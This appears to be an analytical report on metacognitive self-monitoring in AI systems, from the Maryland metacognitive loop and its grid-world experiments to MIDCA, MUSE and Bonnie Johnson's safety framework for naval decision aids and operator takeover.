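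**Guide.** The predictive failure links to the general response "modify predictive models", which links to specific changes this learner can make. It can explore more by choosing a larger share of its moves at random, which may lead it to the reward's new location by chance. It can learn faster by letting each new experience change its estimates more. Or it can reset its Q values and start again. A reset erases everything it has learned, but that includes the old estimates that keep drawing it back to the empty square.

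The monitor recommends one response, the host carries it out, and the monitor keeps the case open. Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues write in *The Metacognitive Loop* that the monitor also stores the state of the ontologies during the repair. If no further violations occur, the change becomes permanent and the case closes.

If the repair fails, the monitor returns to the stored network. It lowers the probability that this response works, possibly to zero, adds any new indications, and recalculates the network's probabilities. The failed repair is also evidence about the cause. For example, if the learner resets its Q values and still finds no rewards, a broken sensor becomes more likely.

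The train program shows why a second pass can be useful. A user asks it to send "the Boston train" to New York when several trains are in Boston, and it sends the wrong one. The user says no and repeats the request. The program's record of the user's wishes now contains a contradiction, since the user seems both to want and not to want the same thing. The first repair deletes the older wish, which removes the contradiction but doesn't correct the choice of train. When the user repeats the request, the contradiction returns. On the second pass, the monitor examines the program's procedures and identifies the assumption that any train in Boston will do as a possible error. The program then picks a different train.

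### Which repair to try first

The monitor often has several plausible responses and needs a rule for choosing between them. Schmill and colleagues give each response an expected cost:

expected cost = cost × (1 − belief that the response works)

This is the average amount wasted on the response, since the cost is wasted only when the response fails. The monitor tries responses "in reverse order of their expected cost", which presumably means lowest first.

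Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reset has a cost of 10 and a belief of 0.7, so it scores 10 × 0.3 = 3. More exploration has a cost of 2 and a belief of 0.3, so it scores 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. The learner explores first because exploration has the lower score. This seems sensible, since exploration has a low cost and a reset discards everything learned so far.

Now suppose exploration fails and its belief drops to 0. Its score rises to 2 × 1 = 2, which is still lower than the reset's 3, so the rule, taken literally, selects exploration again and would keep doing so. A response can never score more than its cost, so a low-cost response can keep being chosen over a high-cost one even when it is certain to fail. A response with a cost of 0 always scores 0, even if it never works.

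When exploration fails, the recalculation may raise the network's belief in the reset, and above 0.8 the rule would choose the reset. But nothing in the formula guarantees a rise that large. Schmill and colleagues write that after a failure the monitor chooses "the next most highly rated response", so presumably their program either excludes responses that have already failed or used a slightly different formula from the published one. Cox and Perlis later wrote that the monitor chooses the response with the highest expected utility, but they gave no formula. A common form of expected utility multiplies the belief by the value of a successful repair and subtracts the cost, which would give a failed response a negative score.

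Engineers who plan repairs for faulty machines usually rank them by cost ÷ belief, again with the lowest first. Breese and Heckerman (2013), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, a paper first presented in 1996, apply this ranking to problems such as a printer that won't print. The reason is that the second repair costs something only if the first one fails. For repair A followed by repair B, the expected total is:

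cost of A + (1 − belief in A) × cost of B

The expected cost is 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 9 for exploring first and 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 10.6 for resetting first. Comparing the two orders algebraically shows that one action should go before another whenever its cost divided by its belief is lower. The ratios here are about 6.7 for exploration and 14.3 for the reset, so both rules put exploration first.

The two rules disagree when the lower-cost response is very unlikely to work. If the belief in exploration were only 0.01, exploration would score 1.98 under the loop's rule and still go first. Under cost ÷ belief it would score 200, so the reset would go first. Starting with the reset is better, with an expected total cost of 10.6 against 11.9 for starting with exploration. As the belief in a response falls towards zero, its cost ÷ belief grows without limit, so a failed repair drops to the bottom of the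 list without a separate rule.

Ottosen and Jensen (2010), in *When To Test?*, credit Joseph Kadane and Herbert Simon with proving in 1977 that this ranking is optimal. According to Ottosen and Jensen, the proof assumes that the machine has exactly one fault and that each repair addresses different faults. It also assumes that repeating a failed repair never helps, that no repair introduces a new fault, and that checking whether a repair has worked costs nothing.

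The loop's repairs don't satisfy all of these conditions. Faster learning and a full reset both treat an outdated model, so the failure of one is evidence about whether the other will work. Checking a repair can also take a long time, because a learner that has just reset its Q values may need thousands of moves to show whether it is recovering. Ottosen and Jensen show that when tests have a high cost, carrying out several repairs before testing the machine can lower the expected total. In one of their examples, combining the first two of four repairs lowers the expected cost from 8.52 to 8.48. Cost ÷ belief would still have been a better starting point for the loop than the published rule, because it ranks a response lower after it fails.

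### What the design leaves open

In *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture*, Cox, Oates and Perlis, two of whom worked on the metacognitive loop for years, give it as one of two examples of approaches with "numerous problems and lack of detail".

One missing detail is when to declare that a repair has failed. The monitor can rely on an explicit report from the host or on new violations of its expectations. But a repair may take time, need a person's answer or work only some of the time. After a reset, the learner has to start from scratch, so it will miss many rewards even if the reset was the right choice. A monitor that reacts to each missed reward will abandon a good repair too early, but waiting too long wastes time on a bad one. Schmill and colleagues call the decision "quite complex" and leave it to further research. The 2005 version's alarm for lack of progress prevents endless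 waiting, but someone still has to decide how long the monitor should wait before the alarm goes off.

Haidarian and colleagues note that the host's designer also has to supply the first expectations. Planning programs make this easier because they already describe what each action should change. The group's simulated Mars rover generated its expectations from such descriptions. In later work, Paisner, Perlis and Cox had the monitor build a network of normal and anomalous states so it could compare new observations with conditions it had already encountered. Even so, the monitor can't learn expectations about a quantity that nobody chose to record.

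The 2005 loop can retrain almost every part of the system, but not the module that runs the loop. Anderson and Perlis call the possibility of training this module "intriguing" but don't pursue it in their paper. The module's lists of anomalies and remedies can change with experience, but the way it uses them is fixed. The 2008 version has a related problem because it works on a fresh copy of the ontologies for each incident. Unless the monitor copies what it has learned back into the original, it will start the next incident with the same mistaken beliefs and may try the same useless repair first. Schmill and colleagues refer to "prior and learned probabilities" but don't describe how the monitor would learn them.

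## Did the metacognitive loop make systems more robust?

In the Maryland group's main controlled experiment, the best monitor raised a learning program's average performance by about 7% after a sudden change. Monitoring helped most when the change was drastic, and a crude monitor lowered performance when the change was slight. The group also attached monitors to dialogue programs, a game-playing program and robots, but it reported those results mostly as single examples.

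### A grid whose rewards change

Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006), in *The metacognitive loop I*, put a Q-learning program on an eight-by-eight grid with rewards in two opposite corners. After every move, the program corrects that move's Q value, its estimate of future reward:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best next Q − old Q)

Here "best next Q" is the highest estimate for any move from the square the program has just reached. The learning rate α (0.5 in this experiment) controls how far one experience shifts the estimate, and γ (0.9) makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The program makes a random move 5% of the time. It therefore adapts slowly to a changed grid even without a monitor.

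The researchers gave the program 10,000 moves to learn, which was enough to find very good routes. Then they abruptly changed the rewards, for example by swapping rewards of 25 and 5, and let it make another 10,000 moves. They tested 22 such changes, with 20 runs of each. They scored performance as the average reward per move after the change, divided by the average a perfect program would get.

They also rated the size of each change:

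size = T/16 + 3V₊ + V₋

T is the number of squares where the best direction changes. V₊ counts penalties that became rewards, and V₋ counts rewards that became penalties. Swapping rewards of 19 and 21 scores 0, because the best directions stay the same. Swapping 10 and −10 changes the best direction on all 64 squares and the sign of the reward in both corners, so it scores 4 + 3 + 1 = 8.

A penalty that becomes a reward counts three times because the program has learned to stay away from it. Even from a neighbouring square, the program would move there by exploring only about once in 80 moves (5% × 1/4). Without a monitor, the program did worse after larger changes (correlation −0.85).

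### Start over or explore?

The first monitor erased all the estimates and started over whenever the expected reward failed to arrive three times in a row. When the rewards of 10 and −10 were swapped, starting over worked far better than gradually correcting the old estimates. When the rewards of 19 and 21 were swapped, the program discarded routes that were still good and lost reward while it relearned them. Across all the changes, the monitor's relative advantage grew with the size of the change (a correlation of 0.79).

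A more sensitive monitor also raised an alarm when a reward took three times as long as expected to arrive, or when average reward per move dropped to 85% of the expected level. It caught drastic changes sooner but also reacted to minor dips, and in some runs the program went through three or four complete sets of estimates.

The researchers then kept the sensitive alarms but replaced the fresh start with a period of exploration. Their last monitor, which they call "sophisticated", triggered either response, depending on how serious the anomalies looked.

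| Monitor | Response after three anomalies | Score over all 10,000 moves after the change | Score over the last 2,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple | Start over | 0.545 | Not given |
| Sensitive | Start over | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Sensitive | 80% random moves for 2,000 moves | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Sensitive | 80% random moves, falling steadily to 5% over 2,000 moves | 0.526 | 0.66 |
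| Sophisticated | Start over or explore, depending on severity | 0.567 | Not given |

The sophisticated monitor gives each anomaly between 1 and 4 points. A reward that falls from 35 to 15 gets 3 points, while one that rises from 15 to 35 gets only 1. If three anomalies total more than 7 points, the program starts over, and if the total is lower, it explores more. For instance, three anomalies of 1 point each raise the share of random moves from 5% to 35%, which then falls back over 2,000 moves. After any response, the monitor waits 2,000 moves before it reacts again, which gives the repair time before it is judged. The researchers chose that number to suit this grid.

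The programs' ranking depends on how long the grid stays the same after the change. Exploration lowered the score over the full 10,000 moves because random moves collect little reward, but by the end the programs that had explored more were outperforming the unmonitored one. Anderson and colleagues expect these programs to rank higher in a longer run.

The gain from 0.530 to 0.567 is modest, and the researchers give no margins of error for these averages. They also designed each new monitor to fix weaknesses that the same 22 changes had exposed, so the sophisticated monitor's point system may fit those changes better than it would fit new ones.

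### When false alarms cancel the benefit

Anderson and colleagues express the trade-off as a condition. Leaving aside the cost of running it, a monitor improves performance when

D × V > F × I

where D is the number of real changes it detects, V the average benefit of responding to one, F the number of false alarms, and I the average loss from responding to one. If a timely restart gains 300 units of reward and a needless one loses 100, one detection makes up for two false alarms but not for four.

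Fixed reward values made monitoring easier in this experiment, because an unexpected reward always meant that something had changed. In a noisy environment, F would rise unless the monitor learned the normal amount of variation. Anderson and colleagues see no reason in principle why their methods would fail there, but they didn't test this.

The experiment may also understate the benefit, because the unmonitored program kept learning and would eventually have recovered on its own. Many deployed systems have fixed components, because continuous learning can cause unwanted drift and random exploration can be dangerous. Once such a system starts performing badly, it continues to do so until something intervenes.

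Accounts of the experiment disagree about moderate changes. Anderson and colleagues write that the sophisticated monitor did at least as well as no monitor "in all cases". They report that it did worse than the sensitive monitor only on some drastic changes, because the program had seen too little of the new grid to judge how serious the change was. Haidarian and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later mentioned "some under-performance in response to mid-range perturbations", as Anderson and Perlis had in 2005. None of them gives a figure for the under-performance.

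Haidarian and colleagues also write that the group built learners with the algorithms Q-learning, SARSA and Prioritized Sweeping, but the 2006 results for monitored programs cover only Q-learning. Without monitoring, all three algorithms coped with changes about equally well, and Anderson and colleagues inferred that monitoring would help the other two as much as it helped Q-learning.

### Trains, tanks and rovers

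Some problems, such as an unknown word, stop a system completely, so doing nothing is never the best response to them. When a user typed "Send the Metro to Boston", the original train-control program replied only that it couldn't process the request. The group's dialogue system, ALFRED, expects to find every word in its dictionary. When "Metro" wasn't there, ALFRED asked what the word meant, learned that it was another name for the Metroliner, and sent the train.

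ALFRED also expects users to answer its questions within a set time. If a user stays silent, it repeats the question, then asks whether everything is OK, and finally may stop expecting an answer. The researchers' comparisons of the monitored and original programs on particular exchanges show that the monitor can fix the problems they had in mind. They don't report how often it helped or asked needless questions in a sample of ordinary conversations.

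In the tank video game Bolo, the monitored player had no plan for hostile pillboxes, small forts that shoot at tanks, and the first one it met destroyed its tank. The monitor compared past attempts to capture pillboxes and found that only pillboxes with intact armour had destroyed the tank. It then looked for an action that would reduce a pillbox's armour. Finding none that was known to do so, it ranked the available actions by their estimated chance of working and tried them until it discovered that shooting at the pillbox reduced its armour.

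The player started with no information about what shooting a pillbox would do, so nobody had written this repair in advance. However, Haidarian and colleagues describe one successful case and do not compare win rates with and without the monitor. Trying actions until one works is also better suited to a game, where losing a tank does little harm, than to a real vehicle.

The evidence for robots is thinner. Anderson and colleagues list a neural-network robot navigation system from a 2003 study among those that monitoring improved, but they give no results for it. Haidarian and colleagues don't include the simulated Mars rover among the pilot studies they describe. Cox and Perlis wrote in 2011 that the loop had been "effective in numerous domains", citing earlier publications but giving no figures for the rover or any other host system. According to the abstract of *Clashes in the Infosphere,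 General Intelligence, and Metacognition*, the project's final report by Perlis and Cox (2012), the group developed a dialogue agent and a robot navigation system to test how general the approach was.

### Can one monitor serve many systems?

Schmill and colleagues conceded in 2008 that a programmer could have written the responses for their reward-collecting program directly. In the 2006 experiment, the researchers had done that, choosing the alarm thresholds, the points and the two possible responses for this one learner.

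The 2006 results are therefore evidence that a monitor can help a learning program, but they don't test the group's main hypothesis that one general-purpose reasoner can serve many systems. The concession doesn't refute that hypothesis, because a general reasoner is least useful where failures are few and obvious, and Anderson and colleagues had assumed that recovery would become harder in more complex environments. But choosing the right repair would presumably become harder there too, so testing the hypothesis required experiments on complex host systems.

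Haidarian and colleagues describe the connection between monitor and host as "plug-and-play" and say that preliminary results from their pilot studies demonstrate that the design works across domains. But the monitored train program dates from 1999 and the grid experiment from 2006, before the group built its general maps of failure. These studies show that researchers can usefully apply the same three steps (note, assess and guide) to different programs, but not that the same monitor works in each.

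A direct test would attach the same core monitoring code to several unrelated hosts, changing only the expectations and responses that each host declares. Researchers would compare this general monitor with no monitor and with a simple one written by hand for each host, and would record how long each took to build. The general monitor might be the better choice even if its repairs were slightly worse, provided it saved enough engineering time.

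In *Review of Metareasoning*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis makes a related criticism of the 2011 collection edited by Cox and Raja, which includes a chapter on the metacognitive loop. He doesn't discuss that chapter, but he objects that contributors rarely explain why their problems need metareasoning. In one of his examples, a robot expects an office at the end of a corridor and finds a cupboard. A contributor had argued that without a meta level the robot would take the cupboard for a very small office. Davis replies that correcting this mistake is ordinary belief updating, for which AI already has several methods.

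Anderson and colleagues discuss rival approaches, including a 2003 system that detects a change in its environment and recalls a stored policy if it has met the new conditions before. They argue that monitoring one's own performance is more general, because it needs no advance knowledge of what might change. They also argue that a monitored program can act optimally until trouble appears, while one that relies on constant exploration always gives up some reward. The grid experiment tested neither argument, because it compared the monitors only with ordinary Q-learning, and the monitored programs also explored 5% of the time.

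### A gardener that learns what its spray does

Cox and Perlis mention a successor to the loop called MIDCA, the metacognitive integrated dual-cycle architecture. It runs one cycle of perceiving, planning and acting in the world, and a second cycle that does the same for the program's own reasoning. *Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) reports the first complete implementation.

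MIDCA's metacognitive expectations are about what its reasoning steps should produce. Planning should produce a plan, and trying to explain a surprise should produce an explanation. In the test, a simulated gardener must remove invasive plants from a ten-by-ten grid without harming native ones. The gardener doesn't know that its herbicide also kills plants in neighbouring squares.

1. The gardener sprays an invasive plant, and the native plant next to it dies.
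2. It tries to explain the death and fails, which violates the expectation that explaining produces an explanation.
3. The meta level retrieves a stored pattern for such failures. If the gardener has just sprayed and nobody else is nearby, its knowledge of spraying is probably incomplete.
4. It sets itself the goal of learning what spraying does, and a learning program works out the missing rule from the failed attempts.

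If another gardener had been spraying nearby, the program could have explained the death at step 2, and the meta level would not have run. The meta level's trigger is therefore narrower than that of the metacognitive loop, which responds to any violated expectation.

Cox and colleagues ran 2,000 random trials in which 75% of the plants were native and the rest invasive, and another 2,000 in which 60% were native. Each trial had between 1 and 20 goals. The results, which appear only in charts, show that the metacognitive gardener achieved more of its goals in both experiments. Its advantage was smaller in the second, where fewer native plants stood next to invasive ones.

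The comparison program neither learned nor used metacognition, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A gardener that updated its model of spraying after every surprise might have done equally well. Cox and colleagues call a comparison between learning with and without metacognition "problematic" because they regard deliberate, goal-driven learning as metacognitive. But a plain learner is the obvious alternative, so Davis's question remains open. Cox and colleagues also cite similar results in other domains as evidence that their findings generalize, but these all come from MIDCA, whose two levels the researchers designed to work together.

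### Self-doubt during training

*Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (Zhang, Su and Li, 2026) applies self-monitoring to training. A learning agent sometimes collapses after long, apparently stable training, and further training on bad signals can make the collapse worse. The paper's controller keeps a "trust" value between 0 and 1, which falls quickly when learning becomes unstable and recovers slowly. Low trust reduces the learning rate, so each new experience changes the agent less.

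Researchers tested the controller on 23 saved versions of an agent trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They corrupted the agent's training by randomly reversing the signal for whether an action had turned out better or worse than expected. After the corruption stopped, they compared recovery with and without the controller. The agent with the controller ended with the higher return in 13 of the 23 cases and recovered more efficiently in 12. If the controller made no difference, it would still have the higher return in 13 or more cases about a third of the time by chance.

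Recovery was more efficient with the controller in 6 of 8 moderate collapses, but in only 4 of 11 mild ones. These groups are too small to show whether the difference is real. According to the abstract, the method nevertheless "significantly reduces late-stage training failures", but the results tables don't include counts of such failures.

The controller in the experiments also differs from the one proposed. Zhang and colleagues define instability by how much the agent's errors in predicting future reward vary, and they present this as an internal signal that works even when outside feedback is unreliable. In their analysis of the experiments, however, the controller lowers the learning rate when the agent's return drops sharply, which depends on the feedback that might be unreliable. They tested the framework only with PPO, though they say it is compatible with other algorithms.

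### Choosing what the agent expects to succeed at

Valiente and Pilly (2024) come closer to a test on unrelated systems in *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, where they built one version for a simulated robot arm and another for a language model. In both, the agent learns to predict its chance of success and favors actions that raise that prediction.

The robot version of MUSE extends Dreamer-v3, a program that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. After training on 10 manipulation tasks, the agent had 20 attempts at each of 10 new ones. MUSE solved 7 of the new tasks and plain Dreamer-v3 solved none. MUSE's predictions of success had an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.63 for Dreamer-v3's estimates of future reward. The 0.63 is puzzling, because AUROC compares successes with failures and Dreamer-v3 reportedly had no successes. MUSE also learned from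 the simulator's signal that a task was complete, so this extra information may explain part of its advantage.

The language-model version played a text game about household chores. At each step, Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, proposed five continuations, and a separate network estimated each one's chance of success. MUSE then took the first action of the one with the highest estimate. The researchers compared MUSE with two ways of prompting a language model: ReAct, which alternates reasoning and action, and Reflexion, which adds written lessons from earlier attempts.

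| Agent | Success on 134 new tasks | Success after five practice attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 35% | 35% |
| Reflexion | 45% | 51% |
| MUSE | 84% | 90% |

MUSE's lead can't all be due to self-assessment. Before practice, its predictions of success were poor, with an AUROC of 0.66, yet it already led Reflexion by 39 percentage points. After practice, its AUROC reached 0.93, but its success rate rose by only 6 points, the same as Reflexion's. MUSE's 6 points were harder to gain because it started at 84%, so they removed over a third of its remaining failures. Valiente and Pilly had also trained MUSE's language model on successful attempts at other tasks, and they credit this training with part of its advantage. Isolating the value of self-assessment would require comparing MUSE with the same trained model choosing at random among its five proposals.

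The two versions share a design, but each has its own self-assessment network and its own way of turning predictions into actions. The robot version adjusts the agent's internal picture of its situation to raise predicted success, while the language version ranks written plans. Neither diagnoses why a prediction is low, although diagnosis was the part of the metacognitive loop that was supposed to transfer between host systems.

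## What did Crowder and Johnson propose, and how much of it was built?

In 2011 and 2012, James Crowder and Shelli Friess proposed giving AI systems machine versions of several ideas from human psychology. Bonnie Johnson, a systems engineer at the US Naval Postgraduate School, later made metacognition part of a safety plan for AI that helps sailors decide when to fire weapons. She describes what a self-monitoring system should do but not how to program it, and her project set out to produce models and safety requirements, not a working monitor. Her plan relies mainly on a human operator to take over when the system detects trouble. Accidents show that relying on an operator can fail even when the alarm is correct.

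### Three ideas from psychology

Crowder and Friess's first paper, *Metacognition and metamemory concepts for AI systems* (2011), is about metamemory, which is knowledge of what one's own memory holds. People asked for Napoleon's telephone number say at once that they don't know it, without searching their memory. A ship-recognition program with metamemory could likewise report that it has no record of a type of ship, whereas an ordinary program would return the nearest match.

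Their second paper, *Extended metacognition for Artificially Intelligent Systems* (2012), adds artificial locus of control and cognitive economy. The psychologist Julian Rotter used "locus of control" for how far people believe that their own actions, rather than outside forces, determine events. In the artificial version, a machine must decide whether to attribute an outcome to itself or to its surroundings. Suppose a drone keeps drifting to the left. If a crosswind is pushing it, it should steer to the right, but if its rudder is bent, it needs a repair. If it always assumed the wind was the cause, it would never request that repair, but if it always assumed the fault was its own, it would keep adjusting controls that worked. The Maryland group's grid program similarly had to decide whether a sensor had broken or someone had moved a reward.

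Cognitive economy means storing and processing no more than a task requires. For example, a person can remember that birds have feathers instead of remembering it separately for robins, gulls and sparrows. But storing less also limits self-monitoring. A program that stores only the average radar echo of each type of aircraft can't determine whether a new echo falls within the normal range for that type.

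Johnson (2022) lists both papers in the references of her conference slides, *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids*, but mentions no program built on them and no test of their ideas. Other researchers worked on metamemory separately. In *Workshop on Metacognition in Situated Agents*, Josyula and Robertson (2013) mention a project by Caro and colleagues that used metamemory to adapt when the constraints on retrieving memories changed.

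### From a wrong label to a crash

Johnson set out her own approach in the talk and in *Metacognition for artificial intelligence system safety* (*Safety Science*, 2022). She traces AI accidents from root causes, such as mislabelled training data, through failure modes (the ways a system goes wrong) to consequences.

Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, reprint her list of 31 root causes. Some arise before anyone uses the system, for example when the training data lack unusual scenarios or when engineers optimise for the wrong goal. Others arise during use, such as when events move too fast for the operator or an enemy inserts false data. The failure modes, which Nagy and Miller credit to the safety researcher José Faria, fall into three categories: the system makes a poor recommendation, the operator and the system work together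 badly, or an attacker interferes. They include both trusting the system too much and ignoring it.

Nagy and Miller give the example of a weapon that uses radar to recognise the point where it should turn. Someone has labelled the point's height as 1,500 feet instead of 1,500 metres, which is more than three times as high. The wrong label is the root cause, the faulty navigation is the failure mode, and the likely consequence is that the weapon flies into the ground.

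A confidence score might not prevent this crash. The weapon could recognise the turning point with high confidence and still crash, because the error is in what it learned about the place. Detecting the error would require an independent measurement, such as an altimeter reading that shows the ground much closer than expected.

Nagy and Miller multiply the 31 root causes by at least 15 functions of a weapon, such as launching and navigating, and get at least 465 combinations for safety inspectors to assess. Their table has only 13 functions, which would make 403. In *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (2021), Johnson, Miller and colleagues add that the root causes may be difficult to detect, predict or prevent. Johnson therefore wants protection during operation as well as thorough testing beforehand. The Maryland group wants a monitor for a similar reason.

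### Four strategies from older engineering

Johnson sorts the remedies into four strategies that engineers used long before machine learning:

| Strategy | Example from ordinary engineering | Johnson's version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Filling an airship with helium, which doesn't burn, instead of hydrogen | Use models that designers can understand, and remove variables that don't cause the outcome |
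| Safety reserves | Building a bridge to carry more than its expected load | Validate the training data, and allow enough time for training and testing |
| Safe fail | Fitting a fuse that cuts the current | Provide manual override, metacognition and explanations |
| Procedural safeguards | Posting warnings and training staff | Audit the system, train its users, post warnings and keep evaluating it |

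The four strategies match those in a paper Johnson cites, *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) by the IBM researcher Kush Varshney. Varshney took them from Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson's work on engineering safety and applied them to machine learning. Johnson's division of consequences also comes from Varshney. In type A applications, such as medical treatment, a wrong prediction can seriously harm someone, while in type B applications, such as film recommendations, a single error matters little.

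For safety reserves, Varshney suggested aiming for more than good average accuracy, for instance by preparing for the worst plausible conditions. Johnson instead proposed checking the data and giving training enough time. Johnson's steps are sensible, but they remove errors that engineers can find, while a bridge's spare strength also protects against loads that nobody predicted.

Safe fail means a system remains safe when it can't do its job. In a 2017 paper that Johnson also cites, Varshney and Homa Alemzadeh described a "reject option", in which a classifier declines to answer when it is unsure and a person examines the case instead. Classifiers often measure their certainty by how far an input lies from the boundary between two categories. Varshney and Alemzadeh warned that this distance is a poor measure of certainty where the training data are sparse, because the boundary's position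 there is mostly guesswork.

Suppose a program learns to separate birds from drones by speed. The birds in its training data fly at 5 to 20 metres per second and the drones at 30 to 50, so it puts the boundary at 25. It then detects a missile moving at 250 metres per second. Because this speed is so far above the boundary, the program is almost certain that the missile is a drone. A reject option based on distance from the boundary would not reject this answer, so the program needs a separate check for whether the object resembles anything in its training data.

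Johnson adds metacognition under safe fail. The system should recognise when its output is uncertain or it may be about to fail, then alert the operator and revert to manual operation. Elsewhere in the talk she defines metacognition more ambitiously, as self-awareness that enables "self-healing and self-management". Her project's poster, written with colleagues, similarly describes it as self-diagnosis that both recognises and addresses failures. To hand over control, a system only has to detect that something may be wrong, but to heal itself it must also find the cause and choose a repair. The Maryland group needed three maps of failure and a probabilistic network to do this.

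### Fourteen capabilities and no algorithms

Johnson lists fourteen capabilities that metacognition should provide. Thirteen of them fall into four groups:

| Task | Johnson's capabilities | What a builder would still have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating uncertainty | Judge the uncertainty of the system's knowledge and of its outputs | A method of scoring, a threshold for action, and cases with known answers to check the scores against |
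| Detecting anomalies and unfamiliar situations | Detect anomalies, new situations and failed components; assess how complex, uncertain and unfamiliar the situation is | A description of normal conditions and a measure of distance from them |
| Predicting failure | Predict the system's own failures, poor performance, high-risk actions and undesirable emergent behaviour | A record of past successes and failures, or a realistic simulation |
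| Remembering past failures | Build a "metacognitive memory" and evaluate past risks, errors and failures | A rule for what counts as a failure, and one for which old cases resemble a new one |

The remaining capability is "constructionist learning: self-sufficient locus of control", which recalls the work of Crowder and Friess. In the talk, Johnson gives no algorithm for any of the fourteen capabilities.

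**Estimating uncertainty.** Uncertainty about knowledge and uncertainty about outputs need different remedies. If a friendly drone and a hostile one are the same model, they look identical on radar, and more recordings won't help the system tell them apart. If the system is unsure because it has seen only three drones of that model, more recordings probably will help. One established method trains several networks on the same data and measures how much they disagree. They tend to disagree more where data are sparse. A builder would still have to check whether disagreement predicts mistakes in the conditions where the ship will sail.

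**Detecting anomalies.** A failed component may be easy to detect, for example when a sensor stops sending data. Complexity is much harder to measure because it has no agreed unit. Counting targets may not capture it, since ten drones flying in a line may be easier to follow than two aircraft that keep crossing paths.

**Predicting failure.** One experiment in Johnson's slides comes close to this task. Daniel Edwards, a student at the Naval Postgraduate School, simulated a ship that uses a laser to defend itself against swarms of drones. The ship won 66% of 161 battles when it shot the closest drone first, and 89% of 112 battles when it shot the armed drone first. He then trained three algorithms to predict whether the ship would win.

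With the closest-first tactic, the least accurate algorithm was right in 27 of 35 test battles and the most accurate in 30. The least accurate one's errors were all false alarms, in which it predicted a loss but the ship won, while the most accurate one twice predicted a win in a battle that the ship lost. If a predicted loss prompts a call for help, the least accurate algorithm would have been the safer monitor, though 35 battles are too few to rank them with confidence. With the other tactic, one algorithm was right in 79% of 34 battles, which is worse than the 89% expected from always predicting a win. All three algorithms predicted the outcome of a tactic, and none monitored whether a decision aid's own reasoning was sound.

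**Remembering past failures.** A system can build a memory of its failures only if someone identifies them. If a ship destroys an approaching object, it may never be clear from the wreckage whether the object was a threat. Serious failures are also rare, so the memory fills slowly.

Walker, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Metacognition for Safe and Responsible AI*, propose a similar store of past successes and failures and, unlike Johnson, give a formula for using it. They multiply the score that guides a system's decision by a factor M:

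M = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(E − β + γm)))

E measures how consistent the system's errors are. The variable m, which they call "mood", rises after successes and falls after failures. The designer sets α, β and γ. If α is 2 and E, β and γ are all 0.5, M is 0.5 in a neutral mood (m = 0), 0.73 in a good mood (m = 1) and 0.27 in a bad mood (m = −1). A score of 0.9 would then become 0.45, 0.66 or 0.24, respectively.

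Walker and colleagues prove that M stays between 0 and 1 and present this as a proof of stability. But every formula of this form has that property, so the proof doesn't show that the adjusted scores are any more accurate. Mood could also mislead a system, because after a long run of success in familiar conditions, its mood will be high when it meets its first unfamiliar case.

Johnson also drew how the parts should fit together. Sensors supply data for a model of the environment, and the metacognitive processes have their own model and memory. In a decision aid, the recommendations go to a human operator. Her diagram of a fully autonomous machine has no operator, and the chosen actions go straight to the machine, so it cannot "revert to manual operation". It would need a fallback it can carry out alone, such as landing or returning to base.

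The project that Johnson led for the Navy in 2021 did not build the design. Johnson and colleagues planned to deliver a report and a presentation containing conceptual models and safety requirements. The final summary calls for more research on all four safety strategies.

### An unfamiliar drone

In a hypothetical example of safe fail, with invented numbers, a ship's decision aid has learned to recognise drones from recordings made over open sea. A new kind of drone approaches along the coast at 25 metres per second, and its radar echo flickers like that of a flock of birds. The sensors detect it 2.5 kilometres away.

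1. The classifier reports birds, with 91% confidence. If the aid had no metacognition, the crew would probably ignore the object.
2. A second program compares the echo with the training recordings. It lies farther from them than 99.5% of familiar echoes do, and the alarm threshold is 99%.
3. The aid raises the alarm, stops giving recommendations for this object and switches to manual operation. Ten seconds have passed.
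4. The operator has to work out what the object is and decide whether to fire.

The drone would reach the ship after 100 seconds. If the crew must destroy it at least 500 metres away, and the laser needs 10 seconds to do so, they have to start firing by the 70-second mark. That gives the operator 60 seconds after the alarm. A missile flying at 250 metres per second would have hit the ship by the time the alarm went off.

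Those 60 seconds are useful only if the operator gets the right information. "Unfamiliar object" is a poor basis for deciding whether to fire. The operator needs to know what is unusual about the echo and to have a camera picture or other evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier. It is also hard to decide whether to display "birds, 91%", which may be a useful clue or may lead the operator to dismiss a real threat. False alarms add to the operator's work. With a 99% threshold, a ship that tracks 500 familiar objects a day will get about five needless handovers.

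Johnson supervised a student study of similar cases, *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*. In its ship-defence scenario, Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) explain that poor training data may lead the ship to fail to stop an attack or to fire at something harmless. They also describe how an enemy could exploit a system that keeps learning. The enemy sends small swarms of harmless drones until the system learns to treat them as harmless, then sends a similar swarm that is armed. A detector of unfamiliar situations would probably miss the armed swarm, because the earlier swarms made it familiar, and so would not trigger the handover to the operator.

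### Does the operator have time to take over?

Researchers have measured takeover times most often in automated cars. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control when there was no emergency. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after a handover. These times can't be applied directly to a ship, because an operator at a weapons console has a different task, but people can evidently take over the controls well before they can use them properly.

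Operators also need to know when to doubt the machine. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. British investigators found that the operators' training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms. The system gave no indication that its classification was uncertain, and such a warning might have helped.

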